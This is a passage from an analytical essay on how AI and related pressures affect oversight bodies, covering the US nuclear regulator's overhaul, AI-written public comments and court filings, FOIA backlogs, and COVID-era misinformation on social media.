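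But common failures can also mislead inspectors about the risk of rare disasters. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180. An independent panel later found that BP had taken falling injury rates at its US refineries as a sign that the risk of major accidents was under control. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so a model trained on injury records could underestimate the risk of explosions in the same way. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) warned that OSHA's reliance on injury rates missed firms whose dangerous conditions had not yet caused serious harm.

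Ranking sites by the chance of a violation also ignores how bad the result could be. Suppose one site has a 30% chance of a violation that would do $100,000 of damage, and another has a 1% chance of one that would do $1 billion. The first comes far higher on the list, but its expected damage is $30,000, compared with $10 million at the second. A regulator can correct for this by multiplying the chance of a violation at each site by the likely damage. But for rare disasters, both estimates have to come mainly from engineers who study how a plant could fail, because past inspection records contain too few cases.

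Targeting rations inspections, but regulators can choose not to ration them where one failure would be intolerable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission permanently stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, however good its record. This is affordable for a few dozen sites but would be far too expensive for 300,000 water polluters. If machine learning saves inspectors time on common violations, a regulator could use that time to watch its most dangerous sites more closely.

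## AI's demand for electricity and the US nuclear regulator

AI can also change a regulator whether or not its staff use it. Since 2025 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has lost hundreds of staff, planned fewer inspections and begun overhauling its rules. Over the same period, the Trump administration has pressed it to license new reactors quickly, partly to power AI data centres.

### Why data centres matter to reactor policy

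*Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would increase data centres' demand for power by 160% by 2030. The report, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, adds that AI companies hope to get 5 to 50 gigawatts of extra nuclear power by 2028. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop, so new plants could not meet that date even if the NRC approved them immediately.

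Technology companies have signed deals with reactor developers, including Google with Kairos Power and Amazon with X-energy. In *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, Murphy (2026) reports that the administration wants to quadruple US nuclear capacity by 2050, and lists electric vehicles and cryptocurrency mining alongside data centres as sources of electricity demand. Quadrupling capacity would be a sharp change for a country that has completed only three reactors in 25 years.

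### Deadlines, dismissals and departures

President Trump's Executive Order 14300, of 23 May 2025, gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and run a new reactor, even one of a new design. An order from February 2025 requires independent agencies to send significant draft rules to the White House for review. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) explains that the public now sees a draft only after the NRC and the White House agree on it, and that if they can't agree, the president decides. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the NRC's experts first proposed. The review has also slowed some rules. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion in May 2025, but it was still at the White House nine months later.

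In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, one of the Democrats on the five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). No president had fired an NRC commissioner before. That September the two remaining Democrats told senators that Trump might fire them too if they disagreed with the White House, including over safety rules.

Congress created the NRC to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion, which is now the Department of Energy's job. Officials from that department now help steer the NRC's overhaul. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained records of a meeting at which Seth Cohen, a lawyer at the department, told colleagues to assume that the NRC would do whatever they told it to. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, testified that he had refused when Cohen also spoke of the NRC "rubber-stamping" other departments' decisions. Another person familiar with that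 conversation told Camacho that Cohen had only proposed simultaneous safety reviews.

An October 2026 rule lets companies support their license applications with data from reactors tested under the Department of Energy or the Department of War. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Reusing good test data is sensible, but when senators asked the new chairman, Ho Nieh, how the NRC would validate the data, he did not answer directly. In November, the NRC narrowed the work of its independent safety committee to novel designs and significant safety issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

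ProPublica counted 443 departures and 57 arrivals at the NRC between late January 2025 and mid-February 2026. Almost 350 people had joined in the last year of the Biden administration. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told the Senate that departures had reached 510 by May 2026, against 59 arrivals (Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026)). Many of those who left were senior specialists, whom new recruits can't quickly replace.

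The White House has proposed cutting the NRC's 2027 budget by 8.1% and eliminating another 196 posts, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. The inspector general's office, which investigates the agency's own failings, would lose 24.2% of its funding. Meanwhile, the NRC expects many more applications. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, from September 2026, calls on the agency to better assess its workforce needs.

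*NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up* (Camacho, 2026) reported in March 2026 that the commission was also close to finalizing plans for fewer safety and security inspections. One draft would have cut the time for inspecting emergency preparations by 56%. According to a letter to Nieh released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the NRC had revised its oversight of reactors and its security programs by September. The letter counts 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents under revision and questions whether the NRC has adequately evaluated their combined effect on safety.

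### Radiation and rare disasters

The most disputed proposal concerns low doses of radiation. Regulators have long assumed that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold:

extra risk of fatal cancer = *k* × dose

The International Commission on Radiological Protection puts *k* at about 5% per sievert. If a million people each received an extra thousandth of a sievert, the formula would predict 50 additional deaths. Roughly 200,000 of those people would die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect the additional 50. Because harm at such doses has been neither shown nor ruled out, both critics and defenders of the formula can cite the lack of evidence. Guerra and Khlaaf note that the main international scientific bodies have weighed the alternatives and kept the proportional model.

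Under the model, every dose carries a risk, so regulators also require plants to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", often far below the legal limit. Executive Order 14300 criticised both the model and this principle. In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing the principle from its rules and requiring action at set dose levels instead. The NRC (2026) says the existing limits for workers and the public would stay. But Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) notes that the proposal would raise the limits on doses from plants' releases into air and water, and the letter to Nieh adds that operators could ask for higher public limits in some circumstances.

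The Department of Energy has gone further and considered raising the public dose limit fivefold. Its staff estimated that looser dose rules could cut the cost of some new reactors by up to 5%, mainly through thinner shielding. ProPublica found that internal documents supporting the change cited a national laboratory's report that its authors compiled with help from the AI assistant Claude. Kathryn Higley, who heads the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, said they had fundamentally misunderstood the science. The laboratory's director replied that respected experts disagree and that the report was meant to inform debate.

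A separate 553-page proposal from July would focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". Its effect depends largely on which risks the NRC counts as credible. Cohen has suggested that regulators should not worry much about hundred-year events, such as a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year. Over a 40-year licence, the chance of at least one such flood at a site is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about a third. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, Nieh hopes to send the commission a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

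### Writing and reviewing applications with AI

Companies and national laboratories also want to use language models to speed up licensing. In a test described by the Department of Energy (2026), software from Everstar turned a safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into a 208-page document in the NRC's format. The software took one day to do work that usually takes a team four to six weeks, and it also identified missing information. An expert who checked the result judged it rigorous.

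The saving depends on how long that check takes, which the department's account does not give. If an expert spends half an hour on each page, checking 208 pages takes 104 hours, or 13 working days. That is still quicker than four weeks, but it removes most of the apparent saving. The comparison is harsh on the AI draft, because people check human drafts too.

Other proposals would use AI for the NRC's share of the work. Dave (2026) estimates in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* that a new system could cut review time by 65% and labour by up to 77%. The NRC already uses some AI, and in June 2026 its deputy chief AI officer, Basia Sall, said the technology was shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). Three months later, the commission was rewriting its AI strategy during a reorganisation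 (Wilkinson, 2026, *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*). The NRC has also changed its deadlines and procedures, so shorter reviews alone don't show how much AI has helped.

Guerra and Khlaaf object that these tools treat licensing as paperwork. Applicants have to work out what could go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow, and then change the design where necessary. The documents record that reasoning. Suppose an engineer asks what happens if a cooling pump fails during a power cut. In working out the answer, the engineer may discover that the plant needs a second pump with its own power supply. A language model could write a convincing page about the pump without anyone discovering the need for a second one.

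Their report also warns that reviewers tend to trust a computer's output and that subtle errors are hard to find in fluent text. It cites a March 2025 NASA review that found no studies measuring how automation affects the people who supervise safety arguments.

Some of their other evidence is weaker. They contrast GPT-4o's score of under 50% on a test of factual questions with the 95 to 99% reliability expected of nuclear systems. OpenAI chose questions for that test that an earlier model tended to get wrong, and the share of test questions a model answers correctly is not comparable to the reliability of a safety system. Models have also become far more capable since then.

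Even a flawless document could leave operators ignorant of their plant's weak points, so the argument about understanding doesn't depend on accuracy. The argument applies more to a tool from Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory that generates engineering and safety reports than to Everstar's test, in which the software reformatted an existing analysis.

### The case for faster licensing

Many people who care about safety also thought the NRC was too slow. Its rules were written for large water-cooled reactors, and some of them fit other designs badly. For example, requiring a set number of operators per reactor may make little sense for a cluster of small reactors with modern controls. Under current rules, a plant may also need a licence amendment to replace the computer model in its safety report with a more accurate one.

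The NRC was already reducing review times without making its evaluations less thorough, according to *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that promotes nuclear power. The NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* reports that the agency finished its safety review of a TerraPower reactor in 18 months, nine months early and 11% under budget.

Delaying a reactor can lead to more deaths if fossil fuels supply the electricity instead. Our World in Data, a research publication, estimates that nuclear power causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour from accidents and air pollution, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, compared with 2.8 for gas and 25 for coal. A one-gigawatt reactor that starts nine months earlier produces roughly six extra terawatt-hours. If that replaces gas, the figures imply about 17 fewer deaths. However, the estimates rely on older European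 data and probably overstate the harm from modern gas plants.

Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the public gets little benefit from reactors that serve only data centres. The benefit depends on what the companies would have done without the reactors. If they would have burned gas, their neighbours get cleaner air. If they would have built fewer data centres, the reactors don't replace another source of power, and the public takes on an additional risk.

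Faster licensing may also achieve less than its supporters hope. Nine months is only 7.5% of a ten-year project, although a more predictable review could make financing easier. Camacho reports that safety advocates blame the lack of new reactors on cheap gas, scarce finance and other things the NRC can't control. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists calls the overhaul an experiment that will show whether overregulation was the cause.

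### How much of this is due to AI?

In January 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT's release, Congress ordered the NRC to write a licensing framework for new kinds of reactor, which the commission finished in March 2026. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to speed up its reviews and changed its mission so that regulation would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear power. Roll Call's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission updates processes to meet new demands* (2026) describes the agency as responding to both this law and Trump's orders.

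Other changes come from Trump's effort to control the whole executive branch. The White House reviews rules from other independent agencies as well as the NRC, and about a third of the staff who had left the NRC by February 2026 took buyouts offered across the government. Losing reviewers makes it harder to license reactors quickly, so data centres' demand for electricity is a poor explanation for the departures.

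AI had more influence on the deadlines and the new routes to approval. One of the orders Trump signed alongside Executive Order 14300 cites a global AI race, and another directs the Department of Energy to use its sites for reactors that power AI. Cohen compared losing the AI race to the Nazis getting the atomic bomb first. Nieh also mentioned data centres when he told senators why the country urgently needed more energy.

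| Change | Main cause | Likely role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing framework for new designs | 2019 law | Very small |
| White House review of rules | Presidential control of agencies | Small |
| Hanson's dismissal | Presidential control of agencies | Small |
| Staff losses | Government-wide cuts, resignations | Small |
| Looser radiation rules | Old scientific dispute, reactor costs | Moderate |
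| 18-month deadlines | Push to build reactors quickly | Large |
| Reuse of other departments' test data | Push to build reactors quickly | Large |

These ratings are judgements, and the causes reinforce one another. A president who wanted to weaken the NRC for other reasons could cite AI to make the case sound urgent. Technology investors put money into reactor companies, and ProPublica found that leaders of several such companies saw drafts of the 2025 orders and could suggest edits. This resembles the railways' influence over their regulators more than it resembles any effect of AI software on the NRC's work.

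### Evidence on safety so far

The United States has not had a serious nuclear accident since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. But a year or two without one is weak evidence about how the recent changes have affected safety. If each of about 95 operating reactors had a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident per year, the chance of getting through 18 months without one would be about 99%. If the risk were ten times higher, that chance would still be about 87%.

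The reactors the new rules are meant for have also barely begun to operate, and several of the rules are still proposals, so the evidence for now concerns the NRC's ability to catch problems. The agency has lost experienced staff, and its lawyers withdrew from a licensing hearing because of "limited resources". The judge said no such withdrawal had happened in over 20 years. Some employees told ProPublica that they think twice before raising concerns that industry or the White House might dislike. In June 2026, GAO (2026) reported that the NRC had implemented none of the nine priority recommendations GAO had made a year earlier, but this is weaker evidence because it doesn't show that the agency got worse.

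Weak oversight has contributed to accidents before. The Fukushima plant had operated for about 40 years when disaster struck in 2011. Investigators partly blamed the close relationship between Japan's nuclear industry and its regulator, which allowed inadequate safety assessments and poor estimates of tsunami risk.

Inspection results could give an earlier warning, but if the NRC inspects less, it will probably record fewer violations even if plants become less safe. Formal objections from its own staff may be more informative, and the letter to Nieh asked for them. But the NRC has also recently overhauled its program for differing views, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026), so a change in the number of objections could be hard to interpret.

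## AI-written submissions to regulators, records offices and courts

Before the NRC or almost any other US agency adopts a rule, it has to publish a draft, accept comments from anyone, and respond to the significant points they raise. Records offices have to answer requests for documents, and courts have to deal with every complaint they receive. These duties help contain hazards because outsiders can use them to warn officials, uncover mistakes and challenge bad decisions.

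Agencies could read every submission partly because writing one took effort. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, argues in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that this effort also helped officials see what people really cared about. AI removes most of the effort, but the number of officials reading submissions stays the same.

Suppose five officials each work seven hours a day and take 20 minutes to read a letter. Together they can read 105 letters a day. If a letter takes an hour to write, 15 people would have to write all day to keep them busy. If AI cuts the writing time to a minute, one person can send 420 letters a day, four times as many as the office can read.

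Samuel Hammond compares a flood of AI-written submissions to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone sends a website so many requests that it can't serve its real users. Overloading a public office likewise hurts everyone who needs it, including people who never use AI. But a website can drop suspicious traffic, while an agency that ignores a real person's letter may be breaking the law. Many senders also have genuine complaints and, like the scientists whose extra papers are swamping reviewers, don't intend to overwhelm anyone.

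### Comments on clean-air rules in California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7 to 5 to reject rules that would have charged fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set sales targets for electric ones. The district had estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Before the vote, the board received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda get fewer than ten comments.

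The comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired the company. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. He did not tell the newspaper who paid for the campaign.

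District staff noticed odd messages, including one that thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written and several that came from the same CiviClick address under different people's names. The staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, as Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three knew nothing about it.

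The three denials suggest that some comments were fake, but five replies are too few to estimate how many. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of fake comments could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. People whose names had appeared without their consent may also have been more likely to reply.

It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the comments. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies using AI in this campaign, though the company offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. Clevinger says the company contacted more than half a million people. If so, a response rate of about 4% would have been enough to produce 20,000 messages. Fake comments can also be produced without a language model. The New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission about internet rules in 2017 were fake.

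Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said they had made a massive difference but, as a consultant, had an obvious reason to say so. Board members also had other reasons to vote no. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and some had sent nearly identical letters drafted by a business group's consultant, according to LAist's *As SoCal air regulators try to phase out polluting appliances*. The day before the vote, a federal prosecutor threatened to sue if the rules passed, and some members cited that threat, LAist also reported. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so the emails could have been decisive, but the evidence doesn't show that they were.

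In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate an alleged AI astroturf campaign against air-quality rules, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote about the case that spring. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people named as opponents of other air-quality rules said they had never sent the comments submitted in their names.

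### More people in court without lawyers

The evidence from courts is much more extensive. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) uses data on more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, and 46 million docket entries, which are the court's records of each motion, response and order.

| Measure | Average before AI | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with a self-represented party | 11% | 16.8% |
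| Self-represented cases per year | 23,210 | 41,490 |
| Docket entries per self-represented case, first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Docket entries per case with lawyers, first 180 days | 18.2 | 22.5 |

By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158% more docket entries per court than before AI. About 87% more cases and 38% more entries per case would give that increase (1.87 × 1.38 ≈ 2.58).

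Almost all of the growth in self-represented cases came from plaintiffs. It was concentrated in types of case that people had often brought without a lawyer before, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and hardly affected fields such as patents. The most extreme example is Vermont, where self-represented cases rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100. Immigrants filed most of these cases, asking the court to make the government decide their long-delayed applications. One online guide advised them to draft the complaint with Microsoft's Copilot and pay a freelance lawyer $150 to check it.

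To look for AI directly, Shah and Levy ran Pangram's detector on 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 filed before 2023, 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The sample includes complaints written by lawyers, so these results show that AI use in court is growing but not how many self-represented people use it.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar pattern in about 2.8 million filings. The share of self-represented plaintiffs rose by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 3 points a year afterwards.

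### Georgetown's objections

Shah and Levy do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect, because everyone got access to the same models at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. But they argue that the rise is hard to explain without AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that even this claim is too strong and offers two other explanations. Household debt has grown, and people who can't pay their credit card bills can't afford lawyers. Federal agencies have also cut back enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, leaving people to bring their own cases.

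Debt doesn't explain the increase well, because people who fall behind on payments mostly get sued, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. Weaker federal enforcement could explain more of the new civil rights cases. But the self-represented share had already risen from 11.4% to 14.5% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, before Trump returned to office. Cutbacks in enforcement may have added to the larger jump in 2025. Georgetown also points out that self-represented filings rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, so AI is not the only possible cause of a large increase.

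Georgetown's criticism of the detector is partly right. Pangram's method is secret, the benchmark that Shah and Levy cite did not test it on legal documents, and detectors can miss paraphrased AI text. Georgetown also worries about false alarms, particularly for non-native English speakers. But the 800 complaints from before 2023 did test the detector on legal documents, and it wrongly flagged only one. It is therefore more likely to have missed AI text than to have created a false trend.

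The third dispute is about the word "burden". Georgetown accuses Shah and Levy of blaming poor people for using the only help they can afford, while companies use AI to file debt-collection lawsuits in bulk. Cases with lawyers have also become busier, as the table shows. But courts have to read good complaints as well as bad ones, so the extra filings add work regardless of who deserves sympathy.

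AI-written filings can make more work for courts. In Minnesota, a court quickly dismissed a man's handwritten lawsuit over his divorce. He then used ChatGPT and Claude to write a new one with 50 additional filings, and Judge Patrick Schiltz needed 14 pages to dismiss that one. Schiltz called the trend an existential threat to the federal courts, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. Across the courts, however, self-represented cases so far take no longer to finish than they did before the pandemic.

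### Requests for government records

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. Between January and March 2026, a subcommittee of the government's FOIA advisory committee surveyed 193 current and former staff who handle these requests. Two thirds were moderately or extremely concerned about the volume of requests, according to the FOIA Advisory Committee's *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026).

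About 46% of respondents said they had received requests written by AI, and 50% didn't know. Of those who said they had, 58% thought AI wrote no more than a tenth of their requests. These are guesses, based on signs such as stilted language or 100 requests arriving within seconds. The subcommittee notes that letter generators and simple scripts could produce the same signs long before language models existed.

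Staff cuts had a larger and better-documented effect. The Department of Education lost 54% of its FOIA staff, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs lost 39% each. Backlogs across agencies grew by 27% in 2025. At Veterans Affairs, overdue requests rose from 1,539 to 3,549.

As a rough comparison, when an office loses 39% of its staff, each remaining employee has 64% more requests to handle, even if no more arrive. If AI wrote a tenth of all requests and nobody would have sent them otherwise, the total would be only 11% higher than without AI. AI-written requests could each take longer to handle if they are unusually vague or broad, but they would have to take far longer than other requests to add as much work per employee as the cuts.

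### Who gains from easier access

The strongest evidence that AI has widened access to justice is the rise in settlements. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter before AI to more than 900, while dismissals by judges rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. More people are therefore getting something from a lawsuit, but the number losing their time and filing fee has grown roughly in proportion. The records don't show what the settlements were worth or how many of these people would once have hired a lawyer.

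Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, so the newcomers are not mainly the poorest. But the total number of self-represented plaintiffs grew so much that these shares still imply a rise of about 30% in the quarterly number with waivers.

AI may help people start a case more than it helps them win. Cohen-Sasson scored complaints for signs of AI writing, such as unusually even sentence lengths. High-scoring complaints cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. Perhaps AI makes weak claims look stronger to the people bringing them, or people with weak claims are more likely to use it.

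Public comments have a similar trade-off. Two residents of Kent, in England, built a service called Objector after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing a planning application near their home. It searches an application for grounds to object, then writes the letter and a speech for the planning committee, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026). This gives residents some of the help that developers get from consultants, but it could also delay homes that other people need.

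### What the remedies would cost

Under a California law signed on 30 September 2026, AI systems do not count as members of the public for the purposes of the state's main laws on records, meetings and rule-making. The law also forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person has contacted an agency. People may still use AI for their own submissions if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person", according to the text on GovBuddy's bill-tracking page *SB 1159* (2026).

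The law has two weaknesses. The new ban applies only to impersonation that uses AI, so if CiviClick's denial is true, it would not have covered the company's campaign. Agencies may also use official detection tools, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes these as tools for images, audio and video, so they would be little help with an email. Two civil liberties groups opposed an earlier version of the bill, arguing that it created barriers to participation without doing much about fraud.

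Identity checks would deal with impersonation more directly. An agency could check that each email address belongs to the person named on the comment, send a link to that address, and count only the comments that people confirm. This would take an honest sender a few seconds. Stricter checks, such as requiring an official ID, would stop more fakes but could deter immigrants, or workers who want to report their employer's pollution. Agencies can reduce that risk by verifying people privately and publishing their comments without names. But identity checks don't stop a real person from sending hundreds of letters.

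Fees limit volume but favour the rich. A charge of $1 per comment would have added about $20,000 to the cost of the California campaign. An industry could easily afford that, but the charge would have put off some residents with nothing to gain personally. Federal courts already charge $405 to file a case, and filings have risen anyway. Agencies could make the first few records requests each month free and charge only for more, although journalists often have good reason to send many.

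AI could also help officials read comments, for example by sorting 20,000 of them into a few dozen distinct arguments, even if each was worded differently. This suits rule-making, where officials are supposed to weigh arguments instead of counting comments. The software could overlook the one comment from an engineer who has found a real flaw, so staff would need to read a random sample of what it sets aside.

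Sorting is riskier in court, where each person has a right to a decision. Shah and Levy suggest letting federal judges use AI to draft opinions, which they say current guidance forbids, or creating a lower court that handles the simplest cases mostly with AI. That could shorten the queue, but people without lawyers, unlike those with them, might have their cases decided by AI instead of a judge.

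An agency can avoid a flood of AI-written comments by choosing a panel of residents by lottery, because nobody can volunteer for one. It pays the panel members for their time and lets them question experts on both sides. Ireland used a panel of 99 citizens to consider its abortion law before the 2018 referendum. A panel would have given the air district a better idea of what residents thought than the 20,000 emails did. But whoever picks the experts can steer the result, and a panel can't replace open comment, since the person who knows about a hazard will probably not be on it.

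The FOIA subcommittee's only formal recommendation was that agencies regularly check whether they have enough staff and technology for their workload. Hiring more readers costs money but doesn't reduce openness. Many of the people surveyed said that talking to requesters, which takes staff time, was one of the best ways to narrow a request.

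## Social media and the response to COVID-19

Officials learn from public comments and complaints, but in an epidemic they also have to get information to the public. No government can check who is washing their hands or staying at home with a cough, so a large part of containment is persuading people to cooperate.

COVID-19 was the first severe pandemic since social media became a main source of news. In February 2020 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO), warned of an "infodemic", a word the writer David Rothkopf coined during the SARS outbreak of 2003. WHO uses the word to mean an excess of information, both true and false, that makes it hard for people to find reliable advice during an outbreak.

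Warnings about the infodemic usually assume that a platform's design puts misleading posts in front of people, who believe them, refuse a vaccine or ignore precautions, and in some cases die. Researchers have studied each of these steps, which makes COVID the best-studied case of a communication technology altering the response to a crisis. They know a fair amount about what people saw and how it changed their intentions, but much less about what people then did.

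### What people saw

Facebook orders posts with software that predicts what each user will react to. Critics blame this ranking for spreading falsehoods. In an experiment around the 2020 US election, researchers gave a random group of users a feed that put the newest posts first. According to *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024), these users saw less from politically like-minded sources but more from untrustworthy ones. After three months, their political attitudes had not measurably changed. The experiment concerned politics, so ranking could have had a larger effect on posts about vaccines.

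*The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (2023) compared trends before and after Facebook began removing vaccine misinformation. Facebook removed some antivaccine posts, along with some that supported vaccines, but overall engagement with antivaccine content did not fall. The antivaccine posts that remained were more misleading and more politically polarised. Deleting posts may have achieved so little because users also find content through the groups and pages they follow.

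Likes and shares are a poor guide to what people see, because most people read without reacting. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) instead uses the number of users who viewed each of 13,206 popular links about vaccines between January and March 2021. The links had 2.7 billion views among about 233 million US users, or roughly one view per user per week. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false accounted for 8.7 million views, 0.3% of the total. Websites with low credibility ratings accounted for 5.1%, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024).

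The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine. The article said that nobody yet knew the cause of death, but most people on social media never click past the headline. The link got 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together.

These figures leave out photos, videos and private messages, where false claims may have been more common. They also cover only links that users had shared publicly at least 100 times. This probably overstates how common false stories were, because people share them more readily than they read them.

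### How it changed their intentions

*Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent* (Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial run in the UK and the US in September 2020, before either country had approved a vaccine. Some participants saw five social media posts containing misinformation about COVID vaccines, and others saw factual posts. Among people who had said they would definitely accept a vaccine, misinformation lowered intent to vaccinate by 6.2 percentage points in the UK and 6.4 in the US, compared with factual information. The uncertainty ranges run from about 4 to 9 points. Misinformation that sounded scientific was associated with larger falls in intent.

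Participants were assigned posts at random, so the result can't simply reflect sceptics seeking out posts they already agreed with. But the trial showed everyone in the first group five misleading posts in a row, whereas flagged links on Facebook in early 2021 got about one view for every 27 users. Someone who moves from "definitely" to "probably" may also still get vaccinated. Heidi Larson, one of the researchers, acknowledged in Imperial College London's *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine* that the study could not replicate a real platform. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, covers this trial and several other experiments and concludes that the average effect on intentions is small.

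Allen and colleagues combined persuasion with exposure. In experiments with 18,725 participants, they tested how 130 headlines changed people's intention to get vaccinated. False claims lowered it by 1.5 percentage points. What best predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful, whether or not it was true. They then used ratings from other participants and machine learning to predict the effect of all 13,206 links, and weighted each by its views:

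effect per user = (views ÷ users) × effect of one view

For the flagged links, this gives about (8.7 ÷ 233) × 1.5 ≈ 0.06 points, close to the team's estimate of 0.05. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service, reports an estimate of 2.28 points for unflagged vaccine-sceptical links, 46 times the team's estimate for flagged ones. Even if the *Tribune* headline had been only half as persuasive as a false claim, it would have lowered intentions by about 0.18 points, three times the effect of all the flagged links.

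This sum gives a user's tenth alarming headline the same effect as the first, and it leaves out how quickly such effects fade. Both simplifications probably inflate the estimates, especially for the links that people saw most often. But the gap is 46-fold, so correcting for them would probably not change the conclusion that flagged falsehoods did the smaller part of the damage.

### From intentions to deaths

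In an exploratory analysis, Allen and colleagues estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the vaccine-sceptical links. A fall of 2.28 percentage points in the intention to get vaccinated among 233 million users would be about 5.3 million people, so the estimate assumes that many of them would not have acted on their doubts. The estimate is based on survey answers, because nobody matched what people saw on Facebook with their vaccination records. At a purely illustrative rate of one death for every 500 people who refused the vaccine, 3 million refusals would have led to 6,000 deaths.

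The evidence on deaths is better for television. *Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022) compared the audiences of Sean Hannity and Tucker Carlson, whose opinion shows ran back to back on Fox News. The two shows covered similar subjects in similar ways until January 2020. Carlson then treated the virus as a serious threat, while Hannity largely ignored it or played it down until early March. In a survey of 1,045 Fox viewers aged 55 or over, Hannity's viewers were four or five days later than others to take precautions such as washing their hands more often or avoiding large events, while Carlson's viewers were three or four days earlier.

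People who were less worried about the virus may already have preferred Hannity. To account for this, Bursztyn and colleagues used differences in when people usually watch television. In some places, more people have the television on when Hannity's show airs, and if Fox is popular there, more of them end up watching it. They excluded Hannity's own audience when measuring these habits. By this method, a one-standard-deviation increase in Hannity's audience relative to Carlson's raised a county's deaths by 26% as of 28 March 2020. A simpler comparison that controlled for age, income, health and politics gave an increase of 4%.

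The two estimates are far apart, and the country had recorded only about 2,000 deaths by then, so a large percentage could mean few deaths in any one county. But the timing supports a causal explanation. The difference between the shows peaked in mid-February, and the difference in viewers' precautions peaked about two weeks later. The differences in cases and deaths followed at similar intervals.

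Carlson's viewers took precautions sooner, though his show later hosted a virologist who alleged that the Chinese Communist Party had made the virus as a weapon. As with the *Tribune* story, the truth of a claim did not determine whether it made people safer.

### The sceptics' case

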